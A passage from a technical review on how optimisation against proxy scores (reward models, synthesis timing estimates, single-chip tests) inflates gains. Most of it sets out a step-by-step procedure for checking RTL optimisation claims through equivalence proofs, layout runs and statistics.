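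Later studies have found the same rise and fall in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers training methods without a separate reward model, and uses GPT-4's judgements as the measure of true quality. The reinforcement-learning curve fitted its results well, but the quadratic in d used for best-of-n selection fitted about equally well. Noise in the training data can make quality peak earlier. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment with 25 per cent label noise, in which quality fell once n exceeded 16. Combining several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, according to research cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

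Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, filled a gap in the original results, which gave no clear rule for the effect of more training data. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 questions. They also proved an upper limit on the true gain, assuming that true quality follows a normal distribution:

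$$\text{true gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the permitted KL distance, M is the number of training comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given question. At first the limit rises with √K, which matches the straight part of the 2022 curve. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more data can raise the limit, not more search.

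In the experiments, the highest true gain at any n followed √log M closely as the amount of data, M, rose from 600 to 300,000. That 500-fold increase in data raises √log M by only 40 per cent. The exact form is less certain, because for the smallest proxy log M fitted almost as well, explaining 99.0 per cent of the variation compared with 99.2 per cent for √log M. The theorem explains why the gain stops growing, but not why it falls.

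Both gold-model experiments measure how far a proxy departs from the gold model, but the gold model may itself differ from what people want. A circuit study that treated routed timing as the truth would have the same limitation.

### A circuit that evolved on one chip

Testing candidates on real hardware avoids simulation errors, but the result may hold only for the device and conditions tested. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known example. Thompson used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of designs and breeds new ones from the best by mixing pairs and making random changes. Each design was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10-by-10-cell corner of an FPGA.

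Thompson's circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz square wave from a 10-kilohertz one by holding its output at a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but the circuit had no clock and no components outside the chip. Each cell responds within 5 nanoseconds, while the waves take 1 million and 100,000 nanoseconds per cycle, respectively.

The score was the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones, measured over ten half-second bursts in random order. Thompson first had to correct a fault in this score. The equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a useless circuit that connected the input straight to the output scored above zero, and the search got stuck on such circuits. He rescaled the readings so that these circuits scored zero.

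The search ran for 5,000 generations of 50 designs, or about 250,000 tests at five seconds each, and took two to three weeks. The final circuit behaved perfectly when observed on an oscilloscope.

Thompson then fixed as many cells as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells had to stay active, and some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output. Fixing one of these still made the circuit work very badly. He suggests they influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a logic diagram.

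The circuit also depended on temperature. The chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2 degrees Celsius during evolution, and the circuit worked throughout that range. The output for the faster tone was no longer steady at 43.0 degrees, and the output for the slower tone was no longer steady at 23.5 degrees.

When Thompson loaded the final population into another region of the same chip, the best design's score fell by about 7 per cent. A different design in the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations of evolution restored perfect performance. He expected trouble on a different chip of the same type, but the paper doesn't report testing one. He proposed scoring each design on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

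In the normal model, the true gain has a standard deviation of 3 per cent and the error has a standard deviation of 4 per cent. If each chip adds its own independent error, averaging over ten chips would divide the variance of the error by ten and raise the real share of the winning score from 36 to 85 per cent.

Thompson wanted evolution to use any physical effects in the silicon, so he didn't regard the circuit's reliance on them as a failure. He also thought the circuit took up much less of the chip than a human design would. Ordinary chip design prevents most such effects by using a clock and standard cells with known behaviour. But a search that timed ordinary circuits on a single FPGA at room temperature would still favour designs that suited that board. The adder measurements mattvenn proposed would have a similar weakness if they covered only one chip.

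### Noise, blind spots and faults

| Search | Cost of measuring the target | Candidates scored | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTL code, scored after synthesis | A minute to a day for layout, months for silicon | Up to 360 in RTLScout, 1,600 per circuit in Alpha-RTL | Blind spot for wires and the clock tree, sometimes a fault |
| GPU kernels | Well under a second per run | 5 per problem in the 2026 audit | Fault in the tests, timing or baseline |
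| Answers chosen by a reward model | A human judgement, or a gold model's score | Up to 60,000 per question | Noise, and a blind spot for unusual answers |
| Evolved tone detector | 5 seconds per chip and temperature | About 250,000 | Blind spot for other chips and temperatures |

The size of a search is a poor guide to the size of the error unless the kind of error is known. Five attempts per problem were enough to produce a 374-fold speed-up from a faulty test, whereas the damage in the reward-model experiments built up gradually as n increased. Kernels are by far the easiest of the four to measure properly, but their scores still contained some of the largest errors.

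Repeating a measurement reduces noise, but it doesn't correct a faulty test or reveal what the test fails to check. The ReLU kernel would pass the original test every time. Thompson's problem can look like either kind of error, depending on how many chips are tested. Repeated tests on one chip would never reveal its quirks, but across several chips the quirks would vary like noise and average out.

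Engineers know most of what a synthesis estimate leaves out and can add it by laying out the design, which is one advantage over reward models. Nobody knows as much about what a reward model leaves out, and even the gold model is only a substitute for people's judgement.

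## How an evaluator can detect the gap

An evaluator can check a claimed speed gain without repeating the whole search. They need the original code, the winning code, the constraints and, ideally, a log of every candidate and its score. The steps below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, because there is no point in laying out a design that computes the wrong function.

| Step | Bad result | What the step can miss |
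|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the function, clock, constraints and baseline before the search | Someone changed the settings after seeing scores | Settings that were wrong from the start |
| 2. Prove equivalence | A counterexample, or a proof that doesn't finish | Errors in speed, area or power |
| 3. Look for unconstrained paths, zero delays and missing power | A figure of zero, or more unconstrained endpoints than in the baseline | Constraints with the wrong values |
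| 4. Compare extreme gains with physical lower bounds | A delay too short for the function | Errors that leave a plausible figure |
| 5. Re-score with another synthesis tool, clock target and cell library | The gain shrinks or disappears | Differences in the real wires |
| 6. Route the winner, other high scorers, a random sample and the baseline | The winner loses its lead | Other operating conditions and variation in the silicon |
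| 7. Compute the shortfall and the rank correlation | A large shortfall, or a correlation near zero | Errors that timing after layout shares with timing after synthesis |
| 8. Plot both gains against the search budget | The two curves move apart | A rare fault that no trial happened to hit |

### 1. Fix the comparison before the search

If the settings aren't fixed before the scores come in, the people running the search can choose settings that favour their winner, perhaps without meaning to. Very small changes to the settings are enough. Chan, Kahng and Woo (2020), in *Revisiting Inherent Noise Floors for Interconnect Prediction*, synthesised an AES encryption circuit for slightly different clock periods. With one commercial tool, going from 300 to 301 picoseconds made the circuit 4.9 per cent larger, although a longer period should, if anything, allow a smaller one. A rewrite of a design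 could therefore appear to gain or lose that much area even if it had no real effect.

The evaluator also needs limits on the measures that the search doesn't optimise. In *LLM-Assisted Verilog Code Refinement for Efficient RTL Clock Gating* (2026), agents rewrite Verilog to save power by switching off the clock to registers that don't need it. They keep a rewrite only if a formal check finds it equivalent to the original and it uses less power than the last accepted version. It must also meet the target clock after synthesis and take up at most 10 per cent more area than the original.

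The evaluator should give the baseline the same synthesis effort as the candidate, since heavy optimisation of the unchanged code accounted for most of RTLScout's gain. They should also record how many clock cycles a design may take to produce an answer. Different constraint files for the two designs are a bad result, unless the difference follows from a change the designers declared in advance.

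### 2. Prove that the circuits are equivalent

Random simulation comes first because it finds many errors quickly. The search described in *ARES* then runs a formal equivalence check, and checks the netlist again after synthesis. The last check matters because the reported delay is for the netlist, which may no longer match the code.

The proof is easiest when both versions keep the same registers. The checker can then treat the registers' contents as free inputs and compare only the logic between them, in a combinational check. A rewrite that adds or removes registers usually needs a sequential check, which covers the circuits' behaviour over many clock cycles. A circuit with n flip-flops has up to 2<sup>n</sup> states, so sequential proofs can take too long for large designs, though they are often practical for smaller ones. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026) describes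 a system that turns netlists back into readable code. The two final sequential proofs of a run together took a median of 2 seconds and at most 251 seconds.

According to *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026), a circuit changed only by retiming, which moves registers across gates, is probably easier to verify than one with arbitrary changes to its storage. The paper also proposes a method that produces a certificate, so an independent program can check the proof.

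An evaluator should check how many cycles a proof covers. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for generated RTL code, uses Yosys to prove that two designs give the same outputs "up to the bounded depth". A proof limited to the first 100 cycles would pass a shortened counter that goes wrong after 127 cycles.

A pipelined rewrite fails an ordinary equivalence check because its answers arrive later. If the designers declare in advance that the rewrite takes two extra cycles, the evaluator can add two rows of registers to the original's outputs and prove that the circuits then agree. *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* (2026) describes a looser method for a benchmark, in which a script compares recorded outputs at offsets from 0 to 16 cycles and passes the design if any offset gives a perfect match. This accepts legitimate pipelining, but it tests only sample inputs and doesn't itself penalise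 a design for answering 16 cycles late.

If a proof doesn't finish, equivalence remains unproven. *GRADE-RTL* (Susan, Shivaranjani and colleagues, 2026), an evaluation of code from nine language models, counts a timeout as a failure. Programs trained to predict equivalence can't replace the proof. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes them as filters because a statistical classifier can't guarantee that it has covered every case.

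### 3. Look for missing figures

The evaluator should read the timing program's own reports, because the search script may have recorded a missing figure as zero. The lists of unconstrained endpoints for the winner and the baseline should be empty, or every entry should have a reason. Extra entries for the winner and an output that never changes are both warning signs.

A power figure can be suspicious even if it isn't zero. In Susan and colleagues' synthesis results for Present, a small encryption circuit, the reference design uses 3.456 milliwatts and Claude's version uses 0.271. The reference design uses nearly 13 times as much power, although the two areas differ by under 1 per cent. The difference could come from a better design or from different assumptions about how often signals switch. Susan and colleagues don't explain it, so an evaluator would want the switching rates for both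 designs.

### 4. Compare extreme gains with a lower bound

If an output depends on n input bits and the largest cell in the library has k inputs, a signal has to pass through enough gates to combine all n bits. The shortest possible delay is therefore

$$t_{\min} = \lceil \log_k n \rceil \times t_{\text{fastest gate}}$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The top bit of a 16-bit sum depends on 32 input bits. With cells of at most four inputs, the path needs at least three gates in series, and combining the inputs takes at least 11 gates in all. If the fastest gate takes 15 picoseconds, any delay below 45 is wrong. This is the kind of check that made Alpha-RTL's 8-bit adder look implausible.

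The bound is far below the delay of a real adder, so a false figure of 100 picoseconds would pass. For a pipelined circuit, the bound applies to the total logic delay across all stages, not to one clock cycle.

Some large gains are physically possible but still need an explanation. In *GRADE-RTL*'s benchmark, the reference design for a multiplier called Schoolbook has 2.35 nanoseconds of slack after synthesis with a 10-nanosecond clock. The version from OriGen, a model specialised in RTL code, has 8.67, so its longest path takes roughly 1.33 nanoseconds instead of 7.65, a reduction of 83 per cent. On an FPGA, OriGen's version used far more flip-flops than the reference, which suggests that it may spread the work over more cycles. *GRADE-RTL* reports no cycle counts, so we don't know how long either version takes to complete a multiplication.

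### 5. Change the synthesis tool, clock and cell library

A gain that depends on one tool may come from a weakness in that tool, as the RTLRewriter pairs showed. ARES uses a commercial synthesis tool for this reason. By contrast, Ping and colleagues measured POET's results with Yosys and OpenSTA, starting from the higher-power version of each RTL-OPT design. Part of POET's 50 per cent power saving on the adder is therefore more likely to disappear under a stronger tool.

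*ChipSeek* (2025), which describes a language model trained to write efficient Verilog, reports a broader test. Its developers varied the cell library (three in all), the synthesis tool (Yosys or Design Compiler) and the synthesis goal, one at a time, and found stable improvements throughout. This method can miss cases where a gain disappears only under a combination of settings, such as a strong tool with a tight clock. Abdollahi and colleagues ran part of this test for PRISM, using three libraries but only Design Compiler.

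An evaluator also needs to test each design at several nearby clock targets and average the results, so that one lucky run doesn't decide the comparison. *Methodology From Chaos in IC Implementation* (Jeong and Kahng, 2010) found that changing timing settings by at most 3 picoseconds altered the worst slack after synthesis by up to 53 picoseconds, about 4 per cent of the circuit's 1,200-picosecond clock period.

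### 6. Route more than the winner

An evaluator can calculate a layout gain from the winner and the baseline alone. With layout results for other high-scoring designs, the evaluator can also check whether the search picked the right one from its best candidates. Results for a random sample of designs from the search log give the shortfall without selection, which the evaluator needs to separate errors that all designs share from errors that the search selected.

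This takes 105 layouts, with five seeds for each of 21 designs, including nine other high scorers and ten random designs. One machine would finish them in under two hours if each layout took a minute, or in about 26 hours if each took 15 minutes.

Susan and colleagues took one circuit into layout, using a 65-nanometre process and a 10-nanosecond clock. The circuit was a PID controller, which keeps a quantity such as a motor's speed close to a set value.

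| PID controller | Reference | RTLCoder's version | Claude's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slack after synthesis | 6.70 ns | 6.76 ns | 6.76 ns |
| Area after synthesis | 4,828 µm² | 4,329 µm² | 27,382 µm² |
| Cells after synthesis | 1,176 | 899 | 6,794 |
| Cells after place and route | 1,902 | – | 6,794 |

Claude's version looks slightly better than the reference on slack alone, but it has 5.8 times as many cells after synthesis. Layout reduced that ratio to 3.6 because the reference gained 726 cells and Claude's version gained none.

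Claude's version has the same cell count after synthesis and after routing, which is odd because layout tools normally add buffers. Susan and colleagues classify 5,190 of the routed version's 6,794 cells as combinational and 739 as sequential, which leaves 865 without a category. If these are buffers from the layout step, the count listed after synthesis may be the routed one. An evaluator could settle this by comparing the two netlists.

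Susan and colleagues publish no timing after routing, so we can't tell whether the small advantage in slack survived. They publish only one layout of each version and describe the case as illustrative. The language models were writing code from a description, not searching for the best timing score, so the example shows how to follow a design into layout but doesn't measure overoptimisation.

### How much layouts vary from run to run

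Layout programs look for a good solution rather than the best one, which would take too long to find. A change that shouldn't matter can lead them to a different solution. Kahng and Mantik measured this in 2002 by changing the names and order of the parts in a netlist, and later studies tested other small changes.

| Change to the input | Effect after routing | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| New names for cells and wires | Up to 7% in wirelength | Kahng and Mantik |
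| Two clock periods 4 ps apart | 191 ps in worst slack, with a clock of about 1,200 ps | Jeong and Kahng |
| Cells fill about 1% more of the outline | Up to 16.4% in cell area | Jeong and Kahng |
| The same netlist with its lines in a new order | Up to 7% in wirelength with one tool, 2.5% with another | Chan and colleagues |
| Clock uncertainty changed by up to 3 ps either way | TNS between −11 and −118 ns | Chan and colleagues |
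| None | TNS between −30 and −69 ns | Chan and colleagues |

(Chan and colleagues cite the 16.4 per cent as a change after synthesis, but Jeong and Kahng measured it after layout.)

The last two rows are for the BlackParrot processor in a 14-nanometre process, each with a different commercial tool. One tool usually gave the same result for identical input, but the other didn't. Chan and colleagues' data also allow an estimate of the noise in the delay itself. The second tool laid out a JPEG image-compression circuit five times with the same settings and a 400-picosecond clock. The slowest path took between 436 and 461 picoseconds, with a standard deviation of 9 picoseconds, or about 2 per cent of the delay.

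A deterministic tool gives the same result each time it runs on the same input, so five such runs count as one measurement. Each run needs a new seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Chan and colleagues found that recent commercial layout tools don't let users set a seed. An evaluator can vary the runs instead by shuffling the lines of the netlist or changing the clock period by a picosecond. This works only if the tool responds to the change, and one tool in their study was unaffected by new names.

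Setting a seed doesn't always make a result repeatable. Cheng and colleagues found that simulated annealing always gave the same result for the same seed, but AlphaChip's training could succeed in one run and fail in another with the same seed.

The noise also depends on the measure. *Bridging the Initialization Gap* (2025) reports results from 50 random starts of a placement method on standard test circuits. On three of the circuits, the estimated wirelength after placement varied by 0.07, 0.09 and 0.38 per cent. Total wirelength is the sum of the lengths of a huge number of connections, so many small differences cancel, whereas worst slack depends on a single path. So a repeatable wirelength score is not evidence that timing is repeatable.

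### A 3 per cent gain over five seeds

Suppose a search reports a proxy gain of 12 per cent. The evaluator lays out the winner and the baseline with five seeds each. On average, the winner is 3 per cent faster. The standard deviation between seeds is 2 per cent for both designs, about the same as in the five JPEG layouts. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2^2}{5}+\frac{2^2}{5}} \approx 1.26$$

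With ten layouts and two averages to estimate, the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval is 2.31. The interval is 3 ± 2.9 per cent, or about 0.1 to 5.9 per cent, so the gain is barely distinguishable from zero.

The shortfall is much clearer, at 12 − 3 = 9 percentage points, with an interval of about 6.1 to 11.9 if we treat the proxy gain as exact. Ten layouts are enough to reject the claim of 12 per cent, but not to distinguish a useful improvement from a negligible one. With 20 seeds for each design and the same averages, the interval for the layout gain would narrow to between 1.7 and 4.3 per cent.

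A single layout of each design would have been weak evidence, because even if the true gain is 3 per cent, the winner would come out slower than the baseline in about 14 per cent of such comparisons.

### Fresh seeds after choosing on layout results

The optimiser's curse applies again when the evaluator uses the layouts to choose a new winner. Suppose ten designs are equally fast, each is laid out once, and speed varies between layouts with a standard deviation of 2 per cent. The best of the ten will, on average, look 3.1 per cent faster than its true speed by chance. Averaging over five seeds reduces this to 1.4 per cent but doesn't remove it. The evaluator should therefore lay out the chosen design again with new seeds and publish only those results. If the design won by luck, its new results will usually be closer to the others'.

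Jeong and Kahng recommend running the layout several times with tiny changes to the settings and keeping the best result. In most of their tests, the best of three runs was on average within 20 picoseconds of the best result they had found. This is sensible for a team making a chip, because the selected layout is the one that goes to the factory. But the best result doesn't show that the new RTL code is better unless the baseline layout is selected the same way. If layout results have a standard deviation of 2 per cent, comparing the best of three layouts of one design with a single layout of an equally fast one would produce an average apparent gain of 1.7 per cent.

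### 7. Compute the shortfall and the rank correlation

An evaluator can interpret a large shortfall by comparing it with the average shortfall in the random sample. If the winner's shortfall is 9 points and the random designs also average about 9, synthesis probably overestimates every gain by a similar amount, and the candidates may still be in the right order. If the random designs average 2 points, about 7 of the winner's 9 points come from selection.

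An evaluator should compute the rank correlation separately for the high scorers, because the search has to choose among them. Noise in the layouts lowers this correlation. If the true layout gains of the high scorers have a standard deviation of 2 per cent and a single layout adds noise of the same size, the measured Pearson correlation is 71 per cent of its true value. Averaging layouts from five seeds raises that to 91 per cent. Noise affects rank correlations in a similar way. A correlation near zero from single layouts could therefore be partly due to noise, as it could in the AlphaChip tests.

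Jeong and Kahng's data include a small test of this kind. They synthesised one AES circuit for eight different clock periods, then laid out every netlist for a 2,000-picosecond clock.

| Clock period used in synthesis | Slack after synthesis, for a 2,000 ps clock | Slack at sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 ps | +400 ps | −249 ps |
| 1,800 ps | +200 ps | −196 ps |
| 1,900 ps | +101 ps | −195 ps |
| 1,950 ps | +51 ps | −449 ps |
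| 2,000 ps | +1 ps | −252 ps |
| 2,100 ps | −97 ps | −214 ps |
| 2,200 ps | −196 ps | −281 ps |
| 2,400 ps | −395 ps | −81 ps |

The netlist that was slowest after synthesis became the fastest layout. The speed order after synthesis matched the order after layout for 13 of the 28 pairs of netlists, which gives a Kendall correlation of −0.07. With only eight netlists, two unrelated measures would give a correlation between about −0.57 and 0.57 in 95 per cent of samples, so the result doesn't rule out a moderate correlation. Each netlist had only one layout. All eight came from the same RTL code, so the test is closer to a comparison of synthesis settings than of rewrites.

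The same experiment shows why the evaluator should time every layout with a separate sign-off program. The layout tool reported that all eight layouts met the target clock period with 74 to 171 picoseconds to spare, but the sign-off program found that all eight were too slow. Jeong and Kahng traced most of the discrepancy to the layout tool's extraction step, which estimated 18.6 per cent less capacitance for the wires. They consider the error consistent enough to correct, but a comparison that used one program for the winning layout and the other for the baseline would be badly wrong.

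### 8. Plot both gains against the search budget

If the log lists the candidates in order, the evaluator can take the best-scoring design after 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 candidates, lay out each one several times, and plot its proxy gain and layout gain against the number of candidates. A widening gap between the two curves indicates overoptimisation.

The layout curve shows how much harm the gap does. In the normal model, the layout gain stays the same share of the proxy gain at every budget. If that share falls, additional proxy gain is worth less and less. If the layout gain itself falls, a design from earlier in the search is better than the final winner. A sudden jump in the proxy gain with no change in the layout gain suggests a measurement fault, and the evaluator should recheck the timing reports for that candidate.

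Two searches with the same settings may end with different results. The ARES developers averaged four runs for each setting they compared. When candidates are drawn independently, an evaluator can simulate many searches from the log of one. The evaluator repeatedly draws 100 candidates at random from the log, takes the best-scoring one each time and averages the results. Jeong and Kahng used this method to estimate how many layout runs were worth making. It doesn't work for a search that builds on its earlier winners, because leaving out one candidate would have changed the ones that followed.

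### Equivalent code written in a more complex way

Metamorphic testing checks whether a program responds correctly to a change in its input when nobody knows the ideal output. To test an RTL optimiser this way, the evaluator rewrites a circuit in a more complex but equivalent form and runs the optimiser on both versions. A good optimiser should produce similarly good circuits from both.

*Rethinking LLM-Based RTL Code Optimization Via Timing Logic Metamorphosis*, from July 2025, applied this test to 153 pieces of code: 54 for logic operations, 27 for data paths, 40 for control over several clock cycles, and 32 for circuits with more than one clock. The researchers added complexity differently in each group. For example, they replaced simple logic with longer equivalent expressions, hid working code behind conditions that were always true, and split one step of a controller into several.

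The test compared RTLRewriter, GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Yosys run alone on the unchanged code. The language models did well on logic operations. Yosys alone produced 3.25 times as many cells for the complex versions as for the originals, while the other three methods all reduced the count to the original number. Results were more mixed for control over several cycles.

| Control logic, after synthesis (Yosys on the original code = 1) | Delay | Area | Power |
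|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original code | 0.91 | 1.78 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, complex code | 0.86 | 7.93 | 3.00 |
| Claude, original code | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude, complex code | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| RTLRewriter, original code | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| RTLRewriter, complex code | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Yosys alone, complex code | 1.01 | 2.93 | 1.00 |

A search that scored circuits only on delay would choose GPT-4's, which were the fastest by this estimate but had almost eight times the area. GPT-4 inserted registers to split the logic, so its circuits may also take more cycles to produce an answer. RTLRewriter lost its area saving on the complex code. Claude's area in the researchers' table is much better on the complex code than on the originals, although they write that every method did consistently worse on complex code.

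With several clocks, the circuits that all three methods produced from the complex code were 6 to 8 per cent slower. The slowdown was 7 per cent with Yosys alone, so it wasn't specific to the language models.

The test is valid only if the two inputs are equivalent. The researchers checked this with simulation and formal verification, but one of their examples may not be equivalent cycle for cycle. They add three waiting states to a traffic light controller between green and yellow. Each state normally lasts one clock cycle, so the light would change three cycles later unless the timer is shortened to compensate. An evaluator who makes similar changes should declare any extra cycles, as for a pipelined rewrite.

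The evaluator also needs to compare the final circuits rather than the percentage gains. Suppose an optimiser cuts the delay of the original from 1,000 to 900 picoseconds and that of the complex version from 1,200 to 950. The complex version improves by 21 per cent and the original by 10, but the complex version still produces the slower circuit. Metamorphic testing won't find an error that affects both versions equally, such as a synthesis estimate that ignores wires. All the figures in this study come from synthesis, so the evaluator would still have to route the resulting circuits.

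### With open-source tools only

Most of the procedure doesn't require commercial software. Yosys and ABC can check equivalence for many circuits of moderate size, and OpenROAD can do the layouts. However, *FormalRTL* reports that there are few actively maintained open-source tools for proving that RTL code matches a reference written in C. An evaluator who has only a C reference may have to rely on simulation.

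A counterexample from an open-source checker is conclusive if simulation confirms it. A missing constraint or an impossible delay is equally conclusive. If the gain disappears after routing with several seeds, the published figure doesn't hold in that open-source flow. A commercial layout tool might still preserve some of the gain, because it may repair slow paths or handle crowded wiring better.

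Without commercial tools, it is hardest to tell whether a stronger synthesis program would have made the same improvement from the original code. An evaluator can partly test this by running long gate-level optimisation on the original in ABC. If that achieves the same improvement, the rewrite wasn't necessary for the gain. If it doesn't, a commercial tool still might, so the evaluator can claim only that the rewrite beats the best open-source baseline tested.

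Results from open-source tools are easier for others to check. Chan and colleagues' licences didn't allow them to say which commercial tool gave which results, so a reader can't tell which one varies on identical input. An evaluator using OpenROAD can publish the tool version, scripts, seeds and finished layouts, which lets anyone repeat the comparison.

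## Building the search so that the gap stays small

A search can use layouts to choose the winning design as well as to test it afterwards. If it routes some candidates before making its final choice, that choice no longer depends on the synthesis score alone.

### Scoring many designs and routing a few

In two-stage selection, the search scores every candidate after synthesis, routes a short list of the best, and picks the one with the best routed delay. Under the normal model, with 1,000 candidates and k = 0.36, the design with the top proxy score has an average layout gain of 5.8 per cent, and two-stage selection can add to that.

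Suppose the search routes the top 20 instead. Their proxy gains average about 12 per cent, so their layout gains average about 4.3 per cent. This is below 5.8 because most of the 20 scored lower than the winner did. But their layout gains also vary, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 per cent, nearly all of it from differences that the proxy misses. The best of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best routed design has a layout gain of

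$$4.3 + 1.87 \times 2.5 \approx 9.0 \text{ per cent}$$

Routing all 1,000 designs would give a layout gain of 9.7 per cent, so routing 20 achieves most of the possible improvement. The synthesis scores are still useful for choosing the 20, since the best of 20 randomly chosen designs would have a gain of only 5.6 per cent.

This assumes that routing measures each design exactly. If results vary by 2 per cent from run to run, as in the five JPEG layouts, part of the winner's lead is luck. The average true gain falls to

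$$4.3 + 1.87 \times \frac{2.5^2}{\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2^2}} \approx 7.9 \text{ per cent}$$

The winner's own layout would show a gain of about 10.3 per cent, which is why the published figure should come from fresh layouts.

| Designs routed, out of 1,000 | Layout gain of the winner, accurate routing | Layout gain of the winner, one noisy layout each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 7.4% |
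| 20 | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 8.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.7% | 8.1% |

With noisy layouts, routing all 1,000 designs is no better than routing 100, because a low-scoring design that comes first usually does so by chance. Repeating layouts is a better use of the time. Five layouts for each of 20 designs give 8.7 per cent, while one layout for each of 100 gives 8.1.

Laying out a candidate design often takes little time. In *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, a run of the OpenROAD flow took a median of about five minutes on circuits averaging 16,505 cells. At that speed, one machine would take 100 minutes to produce 20 layouts and three and a half days to produce 1,000.

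Routing a short list also protects against some measurement faults. In the earlier example, where one candidate in 1,000 had a faulty score, a search of 3,200 candidates almost always returned a faulty design, and the average layout gain was 0.3 per cent. The top 20 would contain about three faulty designs, and the best of the other 17 would have a layout gain of about 9.5 per cent. This protection works only if the fault shows up after routing. If a slow path has no timing constraint and the layout run uses the same constraint file, the path will still be missing from the timing report.

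The 20 designs also need to differ from one another. If they were small variants of one design and the differences that the proxy misses were only a third as large, the best would have a layout gain of about 6 per cent. PRISM, a search method, penalises similarity among the rewrites it selects for synthesis. When Abdollahi and colleagues removed this penalty, the best result with the same number of synthesis runs fell from 0.98 to 0.92 on their normalised scale.

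### When to stop

A search can stop once the layout gain of its best design levels off, but that point is hard to recognise because slow progress looks much like none. In the normal model, going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds 1.3 points to the layout gain on average. With noise of 2 per cent, each winner needs about 19 layouts before a difference of that size is twice its standard error. A stopping rule is better at detecting a clear fall in the layout gain, or a proxy gain that keeps growing while the layout gain stays the same.

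PRISM's average best score rose sharply between about 15 and 30 synthesis runs and then flattened. This indicates when more runs stop being worthwhile, but the scores were measured after synthesis, so the gain after layout might have stopped rising earlier.

### Discounting scores

The search can multiply each proxy gain by a factor k to get a realistic forecast of the layout gain. It can estimate k by routing a sample of designs and taking the slope of a straight line fitted to layout gain against proxy gain.

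The short list is a poor sample for estimating the slope k because its scores are close together. In the normal model, the estimate has a standard error of 0.11 with 20 random designs but 0.33 with the top 20, which is almost as large as k. A good estimate therefore requires laying out about 20 extra designs that will probably not win. Using separate discounts for compact and long-wired designs can change the winner, but estimating them requires a sample of each style.

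A search can also penalise uncertain predictions. Suppose it ranks designs by μ − 0.5σ, where μ is the predicted gain and σ is the uncertainty of that prediction. Design A has a predicted gain of 9 per cent with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, and design B has a predicted gain of 10 per cent with an uncertainty of 6 points. A scores 8 and B scores 7, so the search picks A.

PRISM does the opposite and adds the uncertainty. With μ + 0.5σ, B scores higher, 13 to 10. This is reasonable for choosing what to measure next, because a bad guess wastes only one synthesis run and a good one may reveal something new, but it is the wrong rule for a final choice that nobody will check. PRISM's σ comes from the disagreement among five models trained on synthesis results, so it can be small for a design with long wires because the five predictions are close, even when all of them are wrong about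 the result after layout.

### Refitting the proxy

The search can use routed designs to improve the proxy itself. It fits a correction to them, for example one that predicts the extra wire delay from fan-out, and uses the corrected score in the next round. In the normal model, cutting the standard deviation of the error from 4 to 3 per cent raises k from 0.36 to 0.5 and the layout gain of the top scorer among 1,000 candidates from 5.8 to 6.9 per cent.

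The correction needs to be fitted to designs from the current search. A correction fitted to ordinary adders may fail on the unusual ones that the optimiser finds later, and each new proxy has its own errors that the optimiser can exploit. The correction therefore has to be refitted as the search proceeds, perhaps with 20 layouts per round. Testing it independently requires designs that weren't used to fit it.

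ORFS-Agent does something similar for the settings of the layout tools. In the version that *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design* tests, a language model first chooses which settings to vary. The program then makes six rounds of three full OpenROAD runs, or 18 runs per task. After each round, it fits a statistical model to the measured results from the finished layouts, then tries settings for which the model's predictions are good or uncertain.

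### Predictors that stand in for synthesis

Some recent systems replace synthesis with a faster proxy. Synthesis is itself a proxy for the finished chip, so an optimiser can exploit the errors of both.

*TimingLLM* (Abdollahi, Ashrafi and colleagues, 2026) predicts worst and total negative slack directly from Verilog. One language model, trained on 40,000 small circuits, writes an imitation of a timing report. A second model predicts the two slack figures, with its internal state shifted towards those of three similar circuits from a separate collection of 20,000. The training labels came from Design Compiler's stronger mode.

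On the VerilogEval benchmark, the predictions had a correlation of 0.91 with the worst slack after synthesis and 0.97 with the total slack. The average errors were 12 and 16 per cent, respectively. Predicting the whole benchmark took 323 seconds, or about 3 per cent of the time synthesis would need, judging by the paper's other figures.

This test used no search, since VerilogEval is a fixed set of different circuits that nobody had selected for high predicted scores. An optimiser would use the predictor to compare versions of one circuit. If those versions vary a fifth as much as the benchmark does, range restriction reduces a correlation of 0.91 to 0.40. If synthesis and layout also have a correlation of 0.6 among those versions, and the two sets of errors are independent, the correlation between prediction and layout is 0.24. The top prediction among 1,000 versions then has a layout gain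 of 2.3 per cent instead of 5.8. The real figure could be higher, because versions of one circuit probably share some of the predictor's error.

The circuits are also small. About two thirds of the full collection have 50 gates or fewer, so they contain few of the long wires that make timing after layout differ from timing after synthesis. But the predictor is easy to adapt. For a new cell library or operating corner, the researchers refitted only its last part on 1,000 newly synthesised circuits, and the correlation for worst slack stayed at 0.90 or above. The same procedure might work with routed circuits, but they didn't try it.

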